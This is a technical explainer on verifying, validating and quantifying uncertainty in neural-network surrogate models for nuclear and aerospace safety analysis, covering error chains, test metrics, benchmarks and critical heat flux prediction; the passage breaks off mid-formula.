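# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of neural-network surrogate models in safety-critical engineering

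## Surrogate models and the errors that separate them from reality

A surrogate model is a fast approximation that engineers use instead of a slower or larger model of a physical system. The model it replaces, called the reference model, is usually a simulation code, a program that solves equations for, say, the flow of coolant through a reactor or the stress in a pipe wall. Many surrogates today are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The idea predates neural-network surrogates. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, trace it to the response surfaces of Box and Wilson, fitted functions that relate a system's inputs to its outputs, and treat the subject as a problem of approximating one function by another. If x stands for the inputs and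 C(x) for the reference model's output, the task is to find a function S that is faster to compute and satisfies S(x) ≈ C(x) for all the inputs that matter.

The accuracy of that "≈" matters in a safety decision. A regulator who has to judge whether reactor fuel stays cool enough in an accident cares about the fuel, and the surrogate is one step further from the fuel than the simulation code is. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that this step brings "an extra layer of uncertainty". The practical problem is to estimate how large that uncertainty is and how it compares with the uncertainties already in the code's predictions.

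### Why engineers want one

Engineers use surrogate models mainly to save computing time. Suppose, for illustration, that a code takes three hours to simulate one accident and a safety study needs 10,000 runs to vary break sizes, pump speeds and heat-transfer coefficients over their plausible ranges. One computer would need almost three and a half years. A small trained network can evaluate the same cases in seconds.

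Yao, Yee and Lien (2026), in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*, built a surrogate model of NACIE, an Italian test loop in which about a tonne of molten lead-bismuth circulates by natural convection. They wanted to infer four uncertain physical parameters from measured temperature and flow histories, and such inference takes thousands to tens of thousands of model evaluations. Their surrogate cut the computation for each evaluation by a factor of about 3,000, with a normalised error below 2% relative to the simulation code. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolation method, rather than a neural network. They point out that neural networks often need comparatively large training sets, which is a drawback when each example requires a simulation.

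Once a plant is running, a model may need to produce results in real time. High-fidelity reactor simulations are rarely suitable for this, according to *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), a proposal for common tests of machine-learning models in nuclear engineering. Surrogates can also save memory. An aircraft computer may have too little room for a table that lists the best manoeuvre for every possible encounter, while a network fitted to the table can take up a small fraction of the space.

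### Training a network on simulation runs

In a feedforward network, numbers pass in one direction through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a set of constants b, and puts the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The next layer does the same to h, and so on until the last layer gives the prediction. The network can fit curves and thresholds because of σ, without which the layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

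To build a surrogate, engineers choose a range for every input, pick points spread across those ranges, and run the code at each one. Say they can afford 1,000 runs. They might use 700 as training data, 150 as validation data and 150 as test data. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to shrink the mean squared difference between network and code over the N training runs:

L = (1/N) Σ [S(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ)]²

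It does this by working out which way to change each weight to reduce L, changing it slightly, and repeating the process many thousands of times.

Engineers use the validation runs to make choices that the optimiser does not, such as the number and width of layers and when to stop training, before the network starts to fit quirks of the training runs. These choices also tailor the network slightly to the validation runs, so engineers keep the test runs aside until the end and, ideally, use them once.

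This procedure introduces two errors that an ordinary simulation code does not have. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) calls them sampling error and optimisation error. Sampling error comes from training on a finite and possibly noisy set of examples. Optimisation error is the gap between the weights the optimiser settles on and the best weights available. A polynomial fitted by linear methods has practically no optimisation error, but a neural network does, and training it twice from different random starting points will generally produce different weights and somewhat different predictions.

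### Simulations, tables and formulas

People use the word "surrogate" for networks in rather different positions, and what counts as evidence depends on what the network replaces.

When the reference model is a simulation, engineers can generate new test cases by running it at any input they choose. This requires only computer time, although the amount can be large.

A decision table is a different kind of reference because it is finite and fully known, so engineers can compare the network with every entry. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a table can hold a precomputed score for each possible advisory at each point of a large grid of encounters. Engineers must still check how the network behaves between grid points and whether the table itself gives good advice. Agreement between the network and the table doesn't show that the advice is good.

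Neural networks can also replace empirical formulas, which engineers fit to laboratory tests when theory alone is not accurate enough. A standard example is the prediction of critical heat flux, the heat flux at which boiling stops cooling a surface well and its temperature can jump. A network trained on the formula's outputs inherits the formula's errors. If engineers instead train it on the original measurements, the test error compares its predictions directly with experiment, with no simulation code in between, though it also includes measurement noise. New data then require new experiments. Giacomini and Díez's definition of a surrogate covers both cases, because it allows the data to come from simulators, experiments or empirical models.

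### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) terminology standard, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022), provides common definitions that each ASME subcommittee may adapt. ASME's teaching module, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), gives shorter definitions. Verification compares the numerical solution with the exact solution of the mathematical model. Validation compares the simulation result with experimental measurements. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) estimates the total uncertainty in the result from all sources of error.

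The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) makes the same distinctions and adds two points that are important for surrogates. First, verification and validation each measure the size of a difference, so neither gives a yes-or-no answer. Second, that size is meaningful only for a specified quantity of interest. For example, a model may predict the average coolant temperature very well but the hottest spot on the fuel badly. In the report's mathematical formulation of validation, the real quantity must lie within some tolerance of the prediction, and the model's intended use determines that tolerance.

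These definitions were developed for equation solvers, and a network trained on code output does not solve equations in the usual sense. The natural extension is to let verification cover any check that a model correctly solves or reproduces what its makers specified, including a comparison of a network with its code. This comparison is a limited form of verification, because a network that agrees with a faulty code reproduces the fault. The National Research Council cautions that comparing one code with another can help to find errors but does not in general suffice to verify either.

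Machine learning and engineering use the word "validation" differently. The "validation data" of the previous section are 150 more simulation runs. A network can predict them accurately without anyone having compared it with a thermometer reading, so this test does not validate it in the engineering sense. Jakeman and colleagues also distinguish validation from the "cross validation" of machine learning, which estimates accuracy on data resembling the training data. ASME's module warns of another difference in usage with systems engineering, where verification roughly means checking a product against its written requirements and validation means checking that it meets the user's need.

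Tolerances depend on the context of use, which comprises the decision a model informs, the model's role in that decision and the conditions under which people use it. ASME lists several questions under this heading, including whether the validation conditions are relevant enough to the real system and what the consequences would be if the result were inaccurate. The domain of use is a narrower term for the set of inputs for which a model is approved. Aviation calls it the operational design domain.

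Two regions limit that domain for a surrogate, one covered by the training runs and the other by physical experiments. The experimental region is usually much smaller, because engineers can simulate events they would not want to test, such as the rupture of the largest pipe in a working reactor. An input can therefore be well inside the training data and still be far from any measurement. Deciding whether an input is inside a region also takes judgment. The National Research Council gives the example of dropping a ball. Leaving out a feature such as the ball's texture may make two different experiments look alike, but including every feature that might matter creates a space with so many dimensions that practically every new case falls outside the old ones.

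Uncertainty can be aleatory, meaning natural variability that more data cannot remove, or epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. SimTK's *Glossary and Definitions/uncertainty*, a page on a website for simulation projects, quotes examples of both from an ASME standard on solid mechanics. The yield strength of steel is an aleatory example because it varies from beam to beam within a production lot, and many observations will establish the distribution but not remove the variation. Uncertainty about whether a spring's force grows linearly as it stretches is epistemic, since a few simple tests will resolve it.

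### The error chain

Let S be the surrogate's prediction, C the code's output, M the exact solution of the code's equations, and R what really happens. Then

S − R = (S − C) + (C − M) + (M − R)

This is only bookkeeping, since C and M cancel, but it shows where each kind of evidence belongs.

The difference between the surrogate and the code, S − C, contains the sampling and optimisation errors from training. It is the easiest of the three to measure, by running the code at new inputs and subtracting its outputs from the surrogate's.

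The difference between the code's output and the exact solution, C − M, comes from grids and time steps that are too coarse, iterations that stop too early, and bugs. Nobody knows the exact solution of a full reactor model, so engineers estimate this difference indirectly, for instance by refining the grid and checking how much the answer changes.

The National Research Council calls the difference between the equations and reality, M − R, model discrepancy. It arises because the equations omit some phenomena and simplify others. In some cases it dominates the other error terms, and it is hard to estimate where no relevant measurements exist.

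The difference between C and an experimental measurement combines numerical error, model discrepancy and instrument error, so experiments do not isolate the model discrepancy. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel. If a coarse grid makes the calculated fuel temperature 30 degrees too high and a heat-transfer formula makes it 30 degrees too low, C may agree closely with the measurement until somebody changes the grid. The inputs are also uncertain, because the analyst never knows the plant's exact state. Propagating that uncertainty through the model is one of the main reasons analysts want thousands of runs.

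### A worked example

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes from the reactor, and the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up. The US regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Unless the applicant follows prescribed modelling rules instead, the analysis must account for uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limit. Analysts often express such a requirement as a 95/95 criterion, a bound that holds for at least 95% of cases, stated with at least 95% confidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed revising its emergency-cooling criteria, so the details may change, but the limit was in force in July 2026.

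In this invented example, the inputs are fixed for simplicity. A surrogate predicts a peak temperature of 1,100 °C. Engineers allow 20 °C for the difference between the surrogate and the code, 10 °C for the code's numerical error and 70 °C for the difference between the equations and reality.

Adding the allowances directly gives 1,100 + 20 + 10 + 70 = 1,200 °C, which is 4 degrees below the limit. Combining them as a root sum of squares gives √(20² + 10² + 70²) ≈ 73, for a total of about 1,173 °C and a margin of about 31 degrees. The choice of formula therefore changes the margin by about 27 degrees, which is more than the whole surrogate allowance.

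Adding the three allowances directly is safe whenever each one bounds its own error. This requires no assumption about how the errors relate, because the total error cannot exceed the sum of the allowances even if all three errors reach their limits in the same direction. The sum can be quite pessimistic because it allows for that worst case.

The root sum of squares requires more assumptions. The errors must scatter around zero and be uncorrelated, so that their variances add. The allowances must also mean the same thing, for instance two standard deviations each. For the total to have the same coverage as its parts, the errors should also be roughly normally distributed. Correlation between errors adds a further term under the root. A surrogate's errors could easily be correlated, since an abrupt change in boiling is hard to capture with the physical model, the numerical method and the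 network at the same point.

Squaring is most doubtful for the 70 degrees. If a code uses the same slightly wrong formula in every run, the resulting error is a fixed, unknown offset rather than scatter between runs, so it is epistemic. Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) represent aleatory uncertainties by probability distributions and most epistemic ones by intervals, which gives a band of possible distributions instead of a single curve. A crude version for this example is to add the 70 directly and square only the other two.

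| Assumption about the errors | Calculation | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each allowance is a bound, with any dependence | 20 + 10 + 70 | 1,200 °C |
| The 70 is an unknown offset; the others are random and uncorrelated | 70 + √(20² + 10²) | about 1,192 °C |
| All random; correlation of 0.5 between surrogate and equation errors | √(20² + 10² + 70² + 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 70) | about 1,182 °C |
| All random and uncorrelated | √(20² + 10² + 70²) | about 1,173 °C |

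Suppose the network is perfect, so that S = C at every input and the allowance of 20 vanishes. Direct addition then gives 1,180 °C. The root sum of squares gives 1,171 °C, an improvement of less than 3 degrees. The discrepancy of the equations remains. Suppose also that the engineers have misjudged this discrepancy, and the code leaves out an effect that adds 110 degrees in this particular accident. The code and the surrogate both predict 1,100 °C and agree exactly in every test run, but the cladding reaches 1,210 °C. More training runs would not correct the error, because the same code produces them.

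The NACIE work shows the same separation between surrogate error and code error in a real facility. The surrogate of Yao and colleagues follows the code with an error below 2%. Bringing the predictions closer to the experiment was a separate task, which required them to adjust the code's physical parameters against measurements. Those measurements were also limited, since the loop had no direct flow meter and the flow rate had to be inferred from an energy balance, with an uncertainty of about ±5%.

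### What an error would cost

How much error is tolerable in a surrogate depends on how its output is used. The National Research Council advises matching the rigour of the checks to the importance of the decision. For surrogates, it helps to distinguish offline analysis, onboard use and live monitoring.

In offline analysis, engineers have time to screen 10,000 accident cases with the surrogate and then rerun the fifty closest to the limit with the original code. Many surrogate errors will show up in these reruns and take a few days of computing to resolve. An error is dangerous when it makes a bad case look harmless, because engineers then never rerun that case. The error may pass into a design or a licence and remain for years in every plant built to that design.

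A network that advises a pilot or steers an unmanned aircraft acts within seconds, which leaves no time for a rerun, and its hardware cannot hold the reference table. A single wrong output could cause a collision in some encounters. A low average error therefore gives little assurance, and engineers want to know the worst output anywhere in the domain of use.

Live monitoring falls in between. The surrogate runs alongside the plant, and software compares its predictions with sensor readings to spot faults early. A false alarm may cause an unnecessary shutdown, and after enough of them operators stop paying attention. A missed fault can grow, though a separate protection system is usually still there to prevent an accident. The sensors also keep supplying new measurements for checking the surrogate, which offline studies of rare accidents almost never have. But pumps wear and pipes foul, so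 the plant gradually becomes different from the one the engineers simulated, and a surrogate that was accurate at start-up may not stay accurate.

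## Tests against simulations the network has not seen

The most common evidence for a surrogate is its error on held-out runs, which are simulations kept out of training. This error measures only S − C, the difference between the surrogate and the code, and even that estimate depends on how engineers chose the test inputs and summarised the errors.

### Four measures of error

Let eᵢ = S(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ) be the error on test run i out of N, and let C̄ be the average of the code's outputs over those runs. The last column of the table uses an invented example with ten runs. The code gives peak cladding temperatures from 700 to 1,100 °C in steps of 50 °C for the first nine runs, and 1,220 °C for the tenth. The network is off by 2 °C in each of the first nine and predicts 1,180 °C for the tenth.

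| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | √[(1/N) Σ eᵢ²] | 12.8 °C |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | (100%/N) Σ abs[eᵢ / C(xᵢ)] | 0.53% |
| Q² | 1 − Σ eᵢ² / Σ [C(xᵢ) − C̄]² | 0.993 |
| Maximum error | largest abs(eᵢ) | 40 °C |

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a Q² of 0 means the network does no better than always predicting the average output. Many papers call this quantity R², although R² can also refer to the fit on the training data.

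The tenth case exceeds the 1,204 °C limit, but the network predicts a temperature 24 °C below the limit. The MAPE and Q² alone would still suggest an excellent surrogate. Adding the RMSE to the prediction as a safety allowance gives 1,193 °C, which is still below the limit. Ninety more easy runs with errors of 2 °C would reduce the RMSE to 4.5 °C without changing the dangerous prediction.

The maximum error does reveal the problem, but only because the bad case happened to be in the test set. If a network is badly wrong at one input in a thousand, 150 randomly chosen test runs will miss all of them about 86% of the time.

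All four measures also discard the sign of the error. The sign matters because predicting a temperature 40 degrees too low can lead engineers to approve an unsafe design, while an equal error in the other direction wastes some margin. Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the sign in *Towards certification*, a collaboration between Airbus and Spanish researchers. Their network predicts reserve factors, which score how far a piece of aircraft fuselage is from six kinds of structural failure, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5. On roughly a million test cases, R² for one failure mode was 0.999 and most errors were smaller than 0.01. A few were far larger, and in some of those the network dangerously underestimated the risk. A normal distribution fitted to the errors predicted too few of these extremes.

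### Choosing the runs and keeping them separate

A regular grid is the simplest way to cover the inputs, but the number of simulations multiplies with each added input. Ten values for each of six inputs would require a million simulations. Random points require fewer but leave clumps and gaps. Latin hypercube sampling is a common compromise. For 1,000 simulations, it divides the range of every input into 1,000 equal slices and places the points so that each slice of each input contains exactly one.

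Spreading test runs evenly has a drawback in safety work, since few of them will land near the limit. Engineers can add runs there and report the errors from those runs separately, so that averaging with easier cases does not hide them.

Test runs must also be independent of the training runs. Leakage, where information from the test data passes into training, makes the test error look too small. Suppose a data set holds 100 transients of 1,000 time steps each. If software splits the 100,000 steps at random, almost every test step has training steps just before and after it, and the network only has to fill in a fraction of a second. Holding back entire transients for testing avoids this.

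Test data can also leak in less obvious ways. Lacasa and colleagues point out that rescaling inputs with the mean and spread of the whole data set uses the test data, so engineers should compute them from the training set alone. They also check whether test points lie suspiciously close to training points, compared with the usual spacing among training points. Choosing among network designs by their test error leaks test data more slowly, so teams should use the validation runs for that choice.

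### Training the network again

A single test error describes one network, trained on one set of samples with one random seed. Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating the training with other seeds and other training samples, then reporting how much the error varies. If the RMSE is 3 °C with one seed and 9 °C with another, a reader given only the first number cannot tell that the low error depended on the choice of seed.

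Error on a separate test set does not show, on its own, how that error would change with more data or a larger network. A learning curve shows the effect of more data. Engineers train the network on, for example, 100, 200, 400 and 800 runs and plot the training and test errors each time. If the test error is still falling at 800 runs, more simulations would probably help. If both errors level off at a high value, the network is probably too simple or lacks an input it needs. A test error that levels off well above the training error points to overfitting, which more data may not fix.

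For conventional solvers, theory often predicts how fast the error should shrink as the grid gets finer, and a slower rate reveals a bug. Theory mostly offers no such predictions for neural networks. Jakeman and colleagues suggest starting with artificial problems whose answers are known, then moving to realistic benchmarks. One way to create an artificial problem is to generate data from a network with randomly chosen weights, then check whether training on that data recovers the network's predictions.

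Their 16 recommendations also cover matters that test error does not show, such as how the modellers chose the network's settings and what they did with simulations that crashed. They ask for comparisons with simpler models and conventional solvers, and for a report of the total computation, including the runs that produced the training data. Practice falls well short of these recommendations. They cite a review of over 140 highly cited environmental papers, of which 37.8% compared their machine-learning model with no other and only 19.6% used a formal method to choose its settings.

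### A ten-step procedure

Lacasa and colleagues arrange their checks as a sequence with loops back to earlier steps:

1. Assemble data that cover the region of interest, and record any uncertainty in the values.
2. Split the data and check that the test set resembles the training set without duplicating it.
3. Choose a network and train it.
4. Compute overall measures such as mean squared error and R².
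5. Plot the distribution of signed errors and examine the outliers.
6. Break the errors down by input. A few of the fuselage's lengthwise stiffeners had much more scatter than the rest.
7. Break them down by output. Here the errors grew with the reserve factor, so the network was least accurate where the structure was safest.
8. Shuffle one input at a time and see how much the error rises. An engineer then judges whether the inputs that matter most to the network make physical sense.
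9. Use the findings to improve the data or the training. Minimising relative error, for instance, gives more weight to low reserve factors.
10. Build prediction intervals from the errors on a separate calibration set, and check their coverage on further data.

Steps 5 to 7 would have exposed the bad case in the cladding example. Step 10 needs more care. The intervals they illustrate covered about 95% of new cases, as intended, but the procedure can produce several intervals: one from all the errors together, one that depends on the output and one for each of the 26 inputs. Using only the region where all of these overlap is the least conservative choice, although they call it the most conservative. The overlap can never be wider than the narrowest interval, so it contains the true value no more often than any of them does.

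### Lift and drag of a wing section

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, assessed the errors of one small network, including by comparison with wind-tunnel data. They simulated airflow over the NACA 0012, a symmetric wing section that NASA uses as a validation case for turbulence models. The simulations covered angles of attack from −10° to 10° and three Reynolds numbers (2, 6 and 8.95 million), which express the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. The network had layers of 28, 128 and 256 nodes and predicted the lift and drag coefficients from the angle of attack and Reynolds number.

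They first tested it by cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. Three repetitions of the whole procedure gave an RMSE of 5.68 × 10⁻⁴ for lift and 2.16 × 10⁻⁴ for drag. For comparison, repeated wind-tunnel measurements of nearly the same lift differed by up to 0.004.

For the final predictions, Kirsch and colleagues trained the network on 90% of the data, which left only five test cases. They therefore trained it 100 times and compared the average prediction at each angle with the largest one. They took the difference, which was nearly always less than 10%, as the surrogate's uncertainty. This probably understates the uncertainty, because each angle had only three to seven predictions, the method ignores those below the average, and networks trained on similar data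 can all make the same mistake.

To compare the predictions with experiment, they combined the uncertainties as a root sum of squares:

U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²)

They estimated the numerical term U_num by refining the simulation grid, and the experimental term U_D from the repeated measurements. U_surr is the surrogate term. They left out U_input, the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, for lack of time and resources, but warned that it could be significant.

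The surrogate's error relative to the wind tunnel was below 20% over most of the range. The main exceptions were lift predictions near 0°, where the true lift is almost zero, so even small absolute errors produce large percentage errors and inflate MAPE. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's, so most of it came from the simulation. The uncertainty bands missed most of the measurements, and the cross-validation result did not reveal any of these problems.

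Kirsch and colleagues also tried a Reynolds number of 4 million, for which they had run no simulations. The predictions were about as accurate as at the other three values, but this was interpolation, because 4 million lies between two values in the training data. Accuracy was worse at the edges of the range. Their follow-up study, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, uses Latin hypercube sampling and compares the edges with the interior.

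### Fuel tanks on 12,000 simulated flights

Fuel vapour in an aircraft tank can explode if it is warm enough and there is enough oxygen. Some aircraft reduce the risk by feeding nitrogen-enriched air into the tanks, and certifying such a system involves simulating more than 10,000 flights to find how often the tanks are flammable. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing trained networks to replace those simulations.

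Their data set held 12,000 simulated flights, each with 15 inputs and 19 outputs that vary over time: ten tank temperatures and nine oxygen levels. They trained the networks on 75% of the data and tested them on the rest. The temperature network took the 15 inputs, and the oxygen network also took the nine initial oxygen levels. An earlier "general" network had predicted 109 outputs, many of them irrelevant to flammability, and had partly learned from filler values that padded short flights to the length of the longest. The new "focused" networks ignored the filler and had a lower RMSE than the general network for all 19 outputs.

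The decision depends on whether each minute of flight is flammable. A minute counts as flammable if at least one temperature is in the flammable range while at least one oxygen level exceeds its limit. Precision is the share of predicted flammable minutes that are actually flammable, recall is the share of flammable minutes that the model correctly predicts, and F1 combines the two.

| | General | Focused | Ensemble of focused networks |
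|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Recall | 0.937 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| F1 | 0.938 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy | 99.918% | 99.961% | 99.973% |

Accuracy is almost useless here, because a program that called every minute safe would be about 99.3% accurate. The four figures for each model together imply that only about 0.7% of minutes are flammable. Recall is more informative about danger because it measures the share of flammable minutes that a model detects. The general network missed about one flammable minute in 16, and the ensemble missed about one in 70. Averaging several networks improved precision much more than recall, so it mostly removed false alarms.

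For the fleet as a whole, what matters is the total flammable time, and missed minutes and false alarms offset each other in that total. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of predicted to actual flammable minutes. The ensemble overestimates the total by about 1% and the focused network by about 3%, while the general network underestimates it by 0.3%. The general network is the worst of the three at recognising flammable minutes, but its total is the closest because its errors happen to cancel almost exactly. A small error in the total therefore does not show that a model recognises dangerous conditions.

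Heidari and colleagues tested three ways to put 95% intervals on predictions. An ensemble uses the disagreement among separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of one network, and quantile regression trains networks to predict the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles directly. When they varied the ensemble from 3 to 51 members, RMSE improved little after the first few, but coverage kept rising until about 23, so choosing the ensemble size by RMSE alone would have given too few members. The ensemble gave the most reliable intervals, though it was sometimes overconfident. Quantile regression gave wider intervals, and dropout's coverage was inconsistent.

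In an out-of-distribution test, the ensemble was retrained without maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels, and then tested on them. Its members disagreed more on these flights than on ordinary ones, so their disagreement could serve as a warning. The test covered only one known kind of unusual flight, and the study gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate.

### Predictions that feed on themselves

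Many surrogates predict a transient one step at a time. The network takes the plant's current state, predicts the state a second later, then uses that prediction as its next input. This repeated prediction is called a rollout.

Let ε be the largest new error that the network makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which a step can multiply an error already present. The error then obeys

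eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + ε

and, starting from an exact state, after T steps

e_T ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.1 °C and 100 steps, the total error stays below 1 °C if L is 0.9, because earlier errors shrink at each step. It can reach 10 °C if L is 1, and about 261 °C if L is 1.05. These are worst cases, but networks with these three values of L could all have the same one-step test error. The bound may also be too low if ε is taken from ordinary test states, because a drifting rollout eventually reaches states unlike any in the training data.

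A one-step test cannot support a claim about a ten-minute transient. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap between one-step and rollout error as one of several cases where the usual metric differs from the quantity needed for a decision. The test should run the network for as long as its users will. In chaotic systems, two nearly identical starting states soon diverge even in the original simulation code, so researchers often compare long-run statistics instead of individual trajectories. These statistics may be enough to estimate an average heat load, but not when a temperature peaks.

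### Faster than what?

A surrogate is useful if it runs faster than the simulation code with acceptable error. Engineers could also speed up the code by using a coarser grid, and they could still use established methods to estimate its numerical error. A fair comparison therefore has to include the coarse-grid code.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and related physics. They required each comparison to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver (79%) failed at least one of these requirements. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which outperformed machine learning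 in seven. The most cited of the ten papers had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against the stronger method.

They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. Among 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 94.8% mentioned only positive ones. However, McGreivy's thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), estimates that about 17 of the 76 papers would still show a speedup against strong competing methods.

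The review's search ended in April 2023, and it excluded Reynolds-averaged simulations and surrogates for overall quantities such as lift, so it would not have covered the NACA 0012 network. It also concerns speed, and a surrogate with an exaggerated speedup may still be accurate. Brandstetter (2024) acknowledged in a published comment, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, that fair comparison is difficult, and called for stronger benchmark problems. One of Brandstetter's papers was among the ten that McGreivy and Hakim re-examined.

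Later work has accounted for computation more carefully. *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a "modest speedup" over a highly optimised solver. Huang and colleagues include the computation needed to generate the training data. If each training example requires a full simulation, engineers must use the surrogate more times than there are examples before it saves any computation. In their test on flow through porous material, a network with an error below 1% saved computation only after more than 30,000 uses, so a safety study of 10,000 runs would have needed less computation with the solver.

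They also found that which network performs best can depend on the benchmark. One popular design beat a rival on every task in one published suite, on 43% of tasks in a second and on 20% in a third.

### A hidden test set for reactor models

*CTF4Nuclear* is designed to prevent this kind of selective reporting. Developers receive training data, but an independent referee keeps the test data, so nobody can retrain until the test result looks good. A public leaderboard shows the scores. The project has gathered data from five kinds of system, including a heat-pipe microreactor and the coolant channels of a fusion reactor, but the first results cover only a simulated molten-salt reactor.

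Each method receives twelve scores, for forecasting, learning from little data, and handling noise and new parameter values. A score cannot exceed 100, predicting zero everywhere gives 0, and a failed task counts as −100. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average of 12 | Short forecast | Long forecast | Extrapolation to new parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyKoopman (linear dynamics fitted to transformed data) | 71.0 | 87.5 | 31.1 | 42.6 |
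| Repeating the last observed state | 62.7 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 90.7 |
| Reservoir computing (recurrent network with fixed random inner weights) | 57.2 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 83.8 |
| SINDy (search for simple equations) | 55.5 | 75.4 | 42.9 | 55.9 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 50.1 | 49.3 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Moirai-2 (pretrained forecasting model) | 47.2 | 84.9 | 72.5 | 93.3 |
| DeepONet (network that maps functions to functions) | 36.6 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 5.0 |

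Only one method scored better on average than assuming that nothing changes, partly because this reactor's state changes slowly and the training set is small. Six other methods, most of them large pretrained models, produced no scores because of memory or time limits.

The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for failure. Reservoir computing failed two of the tasks with limited data and averaged 88.7 on the other ten, where PyKoopman averaged 69.3. An engineer with plenty of simulations might reasonably prefer reservoir computing, even though it ranked third. The scores also mix measures. Short forecasts are scored by RMSE and long ones by comparing statistical patterns, so a high long-forecast score does not mean that the network predicted the right temperature at the right moment.

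The results have no error bars. According to the project, a benchmark's merit does not depend on the statistical significance of individual scores. The missing error bars do matter for choosing a model, because without repeated training nobody can tell whether SINDy's lead of about five points over the LSTM would hold with a different random seed.

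## Blind tests against physical measurements

A hidden test set like the one in *CTF4Nuclear* can contain laboratory measurements instead of simulations. The blind test then measures the whole difference between prediction and reality, S − R, plus some measurement error. The main example in nuclear engineering concerns critical heat flux.

### How boiling limits a reactor's power

Boiling normally cools a fuel rod well, because bubbles carry heat away from the surface and stir the water. Above the critical heat flux, this cooling fails. In a pressurised water reactor, where there is little steam, the bubbles merge into a film of vapour that insulates the rod. Engineers call this departure from nucleate boiling. In a boiling water reactor, a thin layer of water separates the rod from the steam flowing past it, and this layer can dry out. In both cases the fuel keeps producing heat, so the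 surface temperature climbs quickly and the cladding may oxidise or fail.

Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, describe critical heat flux as an important design limit, and note that the large uncertainty in predicting it restricts how engineers can design and run reactors. Analysts track the margin with the departure-from-nucleate-boiling ratio (DNBR):

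DNBR = predicted critical heat flux / actual heat flux at the same place

A departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) of 1 means that the model predicts a boiling crisis. Analysts require a higher minimum because the prediction may be too high. As an illustration, if the ratio of predicted to measured critical heat flux is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 10%, a minimum DNBR of about 1.16 keeps 95% of cases safe, before any extra allowance for the limited number of tests. With a standard deviation of 5%, the minimum falls to about 1.08, and the same fuel could run at a heat flux roughly 8% higher. Better predictions can therefore be worth a lot of money, but underestimating the scatter reduces the safety margin.

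### The lookup table that networks try to beat

The best-known table of critical heat flux, based on experiments in tubes, is the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table. Its inputs are pressure, mass flux (the flow rate per unit area) and equilibrium quality, which is roughly steam's share of the flow by mass and is negative when the water is below boiling point. The user interpolates between entries to find the value for a tube 8 mm wide, then corrects it for the actual diameter D:

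CHF at D = CHF at 8 mm × (D / 8 mm)^(−0.5)

A 16 mm tube therefore gets 71% of the tabulated value.

On the public database described below, the table has a root-mean-square error of 36.3% and a mean absolute error of 19.8%. The benchmark specifications give these figures with the labels swapped, which must be a mistake because a root-mean-square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error of the same data. An example network in the specifications reduces the root-mean-square error to 12.6% and the mean absolute error to 8.0%. Those figures include its training data, but its root-mean-square error on the held-out fifth of the data was only slightly higher, at 13.4%.

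### How the benchmark keeps the answers hidden

The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), launched its benchmark in 2023. Participants could train on 24,579 measurements that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had published. The measurements came from 59 sources over 60 years, all of which used water flowing up through uniformly heated tubes.

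One source supplied 5,252 of the measurements, more than a fifth, so splitting the data randomly into training and test sets risks leakage. The organisers' blind set is a harder test because its 560 points come from four data sets outside the public database. About 250 of those points also lie outside the database's range.

The organisers had to hide more than the measured heat flux. In a uniformly heated tube, the heat that enters through the wall must equal the heat that the water gains, so

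q = G D (X h + Δh) / (4L)

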